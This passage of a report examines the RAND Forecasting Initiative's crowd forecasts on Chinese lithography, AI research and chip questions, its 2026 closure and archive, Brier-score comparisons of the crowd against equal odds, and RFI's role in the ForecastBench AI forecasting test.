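If the answer was "no", the crowd's 37% has a Brier score of 0.27. A lower probability would have scored better, so if RAND used the final crowd forecast, the Delphi group must have put the chance below 37%. But this is very little evidence about which method is better. An event with a 37% chance doesn't happen 63% of the time, so the crowd's forecast could still have been exactly right.

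Suppose the Delphi group had said 30%. The outcome would favor its forecast over the crowd's by only 1.11 to 1, because the group would have given "no" a probability of 70% and the crowd gave it 63%. This is weak evidence, even though the group's score of 0.18 would look like a useful improvement. It would take 22 independent questions with these same forecasts, all ending in "no", to favor the group by 10 to 1. A group that was more pessimistic about every new technology would also score better than the crowd on this question.

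RAND's comparison is more useful for what it suggests about forecasters' reasons. If a small expert group and an open crowd identify similar factors, a research team might choose between them based on cost and speed. The similarity in their reasons doesn't depend on how the DUV question turned out. But the groups could still share mistaken assumptions, especially if they relied on the same news reports.

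### The objection about wording

Low and colleagues call RFI's lithography forecasts useful but "sensitive to wording choices". They make the same criticism of Metaculus's forecasts and say both sets lack detailed reasoning and supporting data. They also fault a 2021 CSET survey of seven experts for vague wording.

Low and colleagues give the term "pre-commercial" as an example. It could describe ASML's EUV machines from 2006 until commercial production with them began in 2019, so two people who agree about China's progress could give dates 13 years apart. The researchers instead forecast when Chinese machines will enter large-scale commercial use, at 7 nm for DUV and at 5 nm or better for EUV. Reaching that stage requires chipmakers and toolmakers to work together for years after a machine first prints a working chip.

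RFI's questions were more precise than "pre-commercial" because they specified a number of wafers per hour and a date. But that number measured only speed. The DUV criteria didn't require a machine to align one layer of a chip accurately with the next, so a fast machine that made many faulty chips could count, while a reliable one that processed 130 wafers an hour in a working factory would not. RFI's wording also varied: its interview with Dang gave the EUV question as whether a Chinese organization would "produce or sell" the machines, but the question itself said only "produce".

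Low and colleagues use ASML's history as a base rate and arrive at the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. They argue that any forecast of a date in the 2020s needs strong justification. The crowd's 45% for EUV before 2030 looks very high next to these dates, but the two forecasts are about different events. A machine could meet RFI's throughput threshold years before Chinese factories used it on a large scale.

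China also may not repeat ASML's timeline. Chinese firms can learn from ASML's technical path and have extensive state support, but ASML depends on about 5,100 suppliers, and China starts with a different base of component makers. The base rate for EUV also comes from a single case, ASML. The wording objection is strong, but the late-2030s estimate is too uncertain to show by itself that the crowd was wrong.

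### Proposals for use in intelligence analysis

One argument for giving officials such forecasts is that bad decisions are expensive. The Federation of American Scientists memo that named RFI and MITRE as possible hosts for a government pilot opens with a quotation from Matheny, RAND's president. He argued that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars, so even a one-point improvement in forecasting accuracy would be worth tens of billions. His argument assumes that leaders would act on the better forecast.

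The memo says that IARPA's earlier tournaments favored questions that were easy to write and settle over questions that were relevant to policy. Attempts to bring probability estimates into intelligence analysis then failed, largely because of internal politics. The memo therefore proposes that officials help write the questions, that forecasts appear in regular intelligence briefings, and that agencies review whether the forecasts affected decisions.

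RFI already did something like the first of these, because researchers and government sponsors requested questions for particular projects. The rest of the process could be slow. RAND published the lithography study 17 months after the crowd stopped forecasting, when the DUV deadline had already passed. Dang's team may have used the forecasts internally before then, but a policymaker waiting for the published study would have got the DUV forecast too late to use it.

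Four days after the date of the lithography study, RAND published a paper on fitting forecasts into intelligence analysts' existing work. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose combining forecasting with structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for testing a judgment. These include scenario planning and red team analysis, in which analysts look at a problem from an adversary's point of view. Forecasting would add explicit probabilities and carefully defined questions without replacing the existing methods.

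This more modest approach could avoid some of the resistance that the Federation of American Scientists described, because analysts could keep their usual methods. It also resembles Foretell's original pairing of crowd forecasts with scenario planning.

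## The 2026 closure and what survives of the AI and technology questions

RFI closed between March 11 and August 1, 2026. On March 11, RAND was still inviting people to become forecasters on its page about the program. By August 1, the RAND Forecasting Initiative site was an archive, with a notice that the program had ended and the platform had shut down. The notice gives no closing date or reason.

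### What the archive keeps

The archive lists totals of 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions over seven seasons. It preserves 298 scored questions and the accuracy rankings, overall and by season, as they stood at the close. Each question's page has its wording and dates, the number of people who answered, the final crowd forecast for each possible answer, and the outcome. Most pages also have a chart of the crowd forecast with one point per day.

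The pages do not show individual forecasts, so nobody can use them to recompute the crowd forecast by another formula, such as one that gives more weight to people with good records, or to separate the Pro Forecasters from everyone else. The pages give only the total number of written rationales, 183,752. The notice does not list the rationales among what the archive preserves, and it says that comments are no longer available, so the public has probably lost access to them too.

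One exchange from 2025 illustrates what the rationales contained. In May, RFI asked how two companies' best models would score on a combined benchmark of AI ability at the end of December, in *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for OpenAI’s highest scoring model* (2025) and *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for DeepSeek’s highest scoring model* (2025). A forecaster on the RFI site noticed that the crowd gave OpenAI a 38% chance of passing 82 points but DeepSeek only a 20% chance of reaching 79, although their current models had similar scores. The forecaster suspected that people were avoiding the highest and lowest ranges just because they were at the ends of the list.

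The same forecaster warned that a revision of the benchmark could lower every score, as an earlier one had lowered the score of OpenAI's o1 model from 90 to 62. Another forecaster traced the earlier revision to mid-February 2025 and argued that RFI should void the question if the benchmark was revised again. RFI later voided both questions without giving a reason on either page.

### The 111 unscored questions

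The 298 scored questions are 73% of the 409 that the program published. The archive does not list the other 111 among its contents.

Some questions went unscored because an administrator voided them. One was *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2021), voided after "back-filled data" changed the figures for past periods. On an earlier version of the question, the crowd's mean forecast for July to September 2020 was $94.6 million, more than twice the actual $41.3 million.

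Other questions were never answered. CSET's question *How will the percentage of highly cited U.S. AI publications* asked for a three-year forecast of Pentagon support for influential AI research. It ended, but an administrator had still not resolved it in early 2026, although a separate page for its first year (2021) had an answer. The two lithography questions were deliberately left unscored, and any questions still open at the closure would also be among the 111.

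It is hard to tell whether 409 is a full count. The 472 questions in the yearly reviews for 2022 to 2024 exclude Foretell's and those from 2025, so overlap between years may not explain the whole difference. The platform also gave each scoring period of some long questions its own page, so an annual review could have counted one question several times.

The old site's averages suggest that it had far more than 409 question pages. In March 2026 it listed an average of 233 forecasts for questions more than six months old, but 200,901 forecasts over 409 questions is an average of 491. An average of 233 would require about 860 pages. Scoring periods might account for all of the extra pages, but the count of 409 could also omit some questions.

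The number of forecasts is easier to check, because each forecast belongs to only one year. The counts in the reviews for 2022 to 2024 add up to about 109,000, which leaves about 92,000 for Foretell, 2025 and early 2026. That is a similar yearly pace, so the archive's total does not appear to omit many forecasts.

### Scoring a question from Foretell

Foretell's questions and rankings survived both later name changes. A forecaster's profile on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site from December 2025 lists six seasons, from 2020 to 2025, and includes both Foretell's topics and newer ones such as "China Lithography" and "Emerging Tech - AI". The archive's seventh season is presumably 2026.

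Some of the background to the questions may not have survived. In December 2025 the site still had a page, *Issue Campaigns*, which explained how CSET had interviewed people about the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley and picked two measures of that relationship and six factors that would shape it. The archive notice doesn't mention this page or INFER's reports to policymakers.

A reader can still work out what a Foretell question from December 2020 measured and why it mattered. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing equipment producers* (2020) concerned the share that would come from China in 2021. The five companies were Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML. Their sales to China mattered because the US government was considering further limits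 on exports of chipmaking tools, and without those tools China would have to keep importing chips.

Sixty-three people made 84 forecasts. The question closed on April 20, 2021, with more than eight months of the year left, and the crowd's final forecast was:

| China's share of revenue | Final crowd forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 20% | 4% | No |
| 20% to 25% | 14% | No |
| More than 25%, up to 30% | 44% | Yes |
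| More than 30%, up to 35% | 29% | No |
| More than 35% | 8% | No |

If the ranges are treated as unrelated categories, the crowd's Brier score is 0.04² + 0.14² + (0.44 − 1)² + 0.29² + 0.08², or about 0.43. Putting 20% on each range would have scored 0.80. If the score is instead calculated by splitting the list at each boundary, which gives credit for near misses, the crowd scores about 0.09 and equal odds score 0.20. Lower scores are better, and the crowd's is about half that of equal odds by either method.

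The page shows only which range was correct, so readers can't tell whether China's share was 26% or 30%. Some pages on the old site gave the exact figure in a resolution note, such as 4.4% for the question on Pentagon-supported papers.

### AI and technology questions with known outcomes

Many of the program's AI questions were about national resources and research. CSET asked *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020) to learn whether the separation between the United States and China in trade and immigration would spread to science. The crowd gave a 75% chance that the share would be above 17% in 2021. The actual share was between 15% and 17%, so there was less collaboration than most forecasters expected.

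In 2022 INFER based several questions on public databases. *How will the U.S. rank in AI skills penetration in 2022?* (2022) used LinkedIn data published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD also supplied the data for two rankings of influential research, *Which country or union will have the second most citations* (2022) and *Which country will have published the second most "high impact" journal articles* (2022). A fourth question, *What percentage of contributions to Github's "very high impact" AI projects* (2022), was about China's contributions to popular AI software. These questions closed on January 1, 2023, after the year had ended but before the data were available, so forecasters were partly predicting what a database would contain.

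*In Stanford University's 2022 AI Report, what percentage of new US resident PhD's* (2022) asked what share of new AI doctorates would go to Asian, Black, Hispanic or multiracial graduates. INFER linked it to a national commission's view that a more diverse field would make the US more competitive. CSET had asked *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research contracts* (2020), but the archive has no daily history for that question.

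Two of INFER's chip questions dealt with policy and supply. *Will the U.S. Congress pass a tax credit for semiconductor manufacturing or design* (2022) had four possible answers. *Will any TSMC fab in Taiwan be shut down* (2023) counted only shutdowns in which an emergency stopped production at a factory for more than a day. According to that question's background, Taiwan had 92% of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity.

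The questions about AI systems themselves include *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*, on whether GPT-5 would come out in 2023. INFER also asked *Will a new song with AI-generated vocals be streamed over 10 million times* (2023) and, on disinformation, *Will any of Meta's 2023 threat disruption reports indicate that a large language model* (2023). After the renaming, RFI opened *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model* (2024), on whether a Chinese model would reach the top three of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of them.

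The table gives the crowd's final probability for what happened. The Brier scores treat all answers as unrelated categories, and the last column shows the score for a forecast that gives every answer the same probability. Before it closed, RFI published the figures for the Pentagon-supported papers, the song, the Meta reports and Chatbot Arena. The other figures are in the archive.

| Question | What happened | Crowd's probability | Brier score | Equal odds |
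|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rank in AI skills, 2022 | Fourth or lower | 21% | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| US AI papers with a Chinese co-author, 2021 | 15% to 17% | 21% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Asian, Black, Hispanic or multiracial share of new AI PhDs | More than 35% | 9% | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Second in influential AI citations, 2022 | European Union | 59% | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Second in influential AI articles, 2022 | European Union | 76% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
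| China's share of contributions to top GitHub AI projects, 2022 | Less than 22% | 57% | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Pentagon AI research contracts, second half of 2020 | $400 million to $500 million | 35% | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Highly cited US AI papers with Pentagon grants, 2021 | 4% to 5% | 21% | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| China's share of chip-equipment revenue, 2021 | 25% to 30% | 44% | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| US chip tax credit by the end of 2022 | Manufacturing only | 56% | 0.28 | 0.75 |
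| Emergency shutdown of a TSMC plant by March 2024 | No | 100% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 released in 2023 | No | 98% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Meta reports a language model in an influence operation, 2023 | No | 84% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| AI-vocal song passes 10 million streams | Yes | 71% | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Chinese model in Chatbot Arena's top three | Yes | 30% | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The crowd did better than equal odds on 11 of the 15 questions. The answer it rated most likely was correct on 10, close to the roughly nine its probabilities implied, so its confidence was about right. But these 15 are not a random sample of the 298, so they can't establish how accurate the program was overall.

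One of the four poor results also depends on the choice of scoring rule. On the AI skills question, the crowd gave a 57% chance that the United States would place third, but it came fourth or lower. Under a rule that gives credit for near misses, the crowd scores 0.45, which beats the 0.58 for equal odds because lower is better. The forecasts on Chinese co-authors and new PhDs remain poor under that rule.

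### Problems with the final forecast

The final forecast is easier for some questions than for others. A question with a deadline closes early if the event happens, when the crowd may still be unsure. Otherwise, it stays open until there is almost no time left for the event to happen. The GPT-5 question ran to the end of 2023, so the outcome was nearly known when the crowd's final forecast was 2%. The Chatbot Arena question closed more than eight months early, on January 23, 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 reached third place. A better comparison would use the crowd forecast from the same point in each question's run, such as 30 days after it opened. The daily charts make this possible for most of the archived questions in the table.

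Some final figures are also not real forecasts. *Of the following companies, which will start volume production on a 3nm chip* (2022) drew 827 forecasts from 84 people on three companies. According to the archive, Samsung and TSMC both started volume production before the September 2023 deadline, but the final crowd forecast for each is 0%. RFI's software probably set the figure to zero once each answer was settled, since it is hard to believe that 84 people following the industry thought this impossible. Anyone who scored the archive automatically would give the crowd the worst possible score on both companies.

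The crowd's 71% on the song question was partly a forecast of how INFER would interpret its own rules. The question was settled by a song from the K-pop group Aespa that featured a virtual performer called Naevis. INFER investigated how the group had made the song before deciding that it counted, and by then it had more than 26 million streams. The old page explained this in a note. Without the note, a reader might take the 71% as a view about the popularity of AI music.

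### Competition, capabilities and risk

Counting the 3 nm question, 12 of these 16 questions are about inputs to AI or competition between countries. They cover researchers, papers, money, software and chips. This fits Foretell's interest in US-China rivalry and INFER's promise to start with American competitiveness. The other four are about AI systems or how people use them, though the Chatbot Arena question is also about competition.

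The questions closest to AI risk were about disinformation, and none of the 16 questions was about an accident caused by AI or people losing control of it. The answer on Meta's reports was "no", even though Meta's report for the second quarter of 2023 described fake accounts in Turkey whose profile photos were probably AI-generated. INFER ruled that images didn't count, because the question was about language models that produce text.

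Interest in AI misuse was high, though. *Before 1 June 2024, will Facebook, WhatsApp, Messenger, or Twitter announce* (2023) was about labels for posts that the platforms suspected AI had written. It drew 1,357 forecasts, about six times the site's average, from 272 people, although it also stayed open for almost a year. The final crowd forecast was 10%.

### The AI ranking

In September 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative site also ranked forecasters on AI questions alone. Sixteen of the top 20 had answered only one or two questions, and 12 of those 16 had answered just one. The leader had a relative Brier score of −0.929 from 21 questions, and the third-place forecaster had −0.764 from a single question.

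If these are totals, as Foretell's scores were, the leader beat the crowd by an average of 0.044 per question. The third-place forecaster's margin was 17 times as large, but it required only one surprising outcome. To lose by 0.764 on a yes/no question, the crowd must have given the actual outcome a probability below about 38%. Anyone who strongly disagreed with the crowd on that question would have finished near the top, while people who did the same on a question the crowd got right would rank low.

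The ranking is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI. The leader's record and that of a forecaster with 19 questions are more informative, but these totals could also come mostly from a few questions with surprising outcomes. The only rankings the archive notice mentions are the all-time and seasonal ones, so the AI ranking may not have survived the closure.

### RFI questions in ForecastBench

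RFI also supplied questions to ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with human forecasters. Its questions are about future events, so an AI system can't repeat an answer from its training data. For questions from forecasting platforms, the researchers could also give the systems the human crowd's forecast.

In the first results, models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo did only about as well as the median forecast from people with little or no forecasting experience, even when the models could see the crowd's forecasts. They did significantly worse than the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record). Those models are now well out of date.

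ForecastBench can no longer get new questions from RFI. The 298 archived questions can't replace them, because the answers are public and newer models may have learned them in training.
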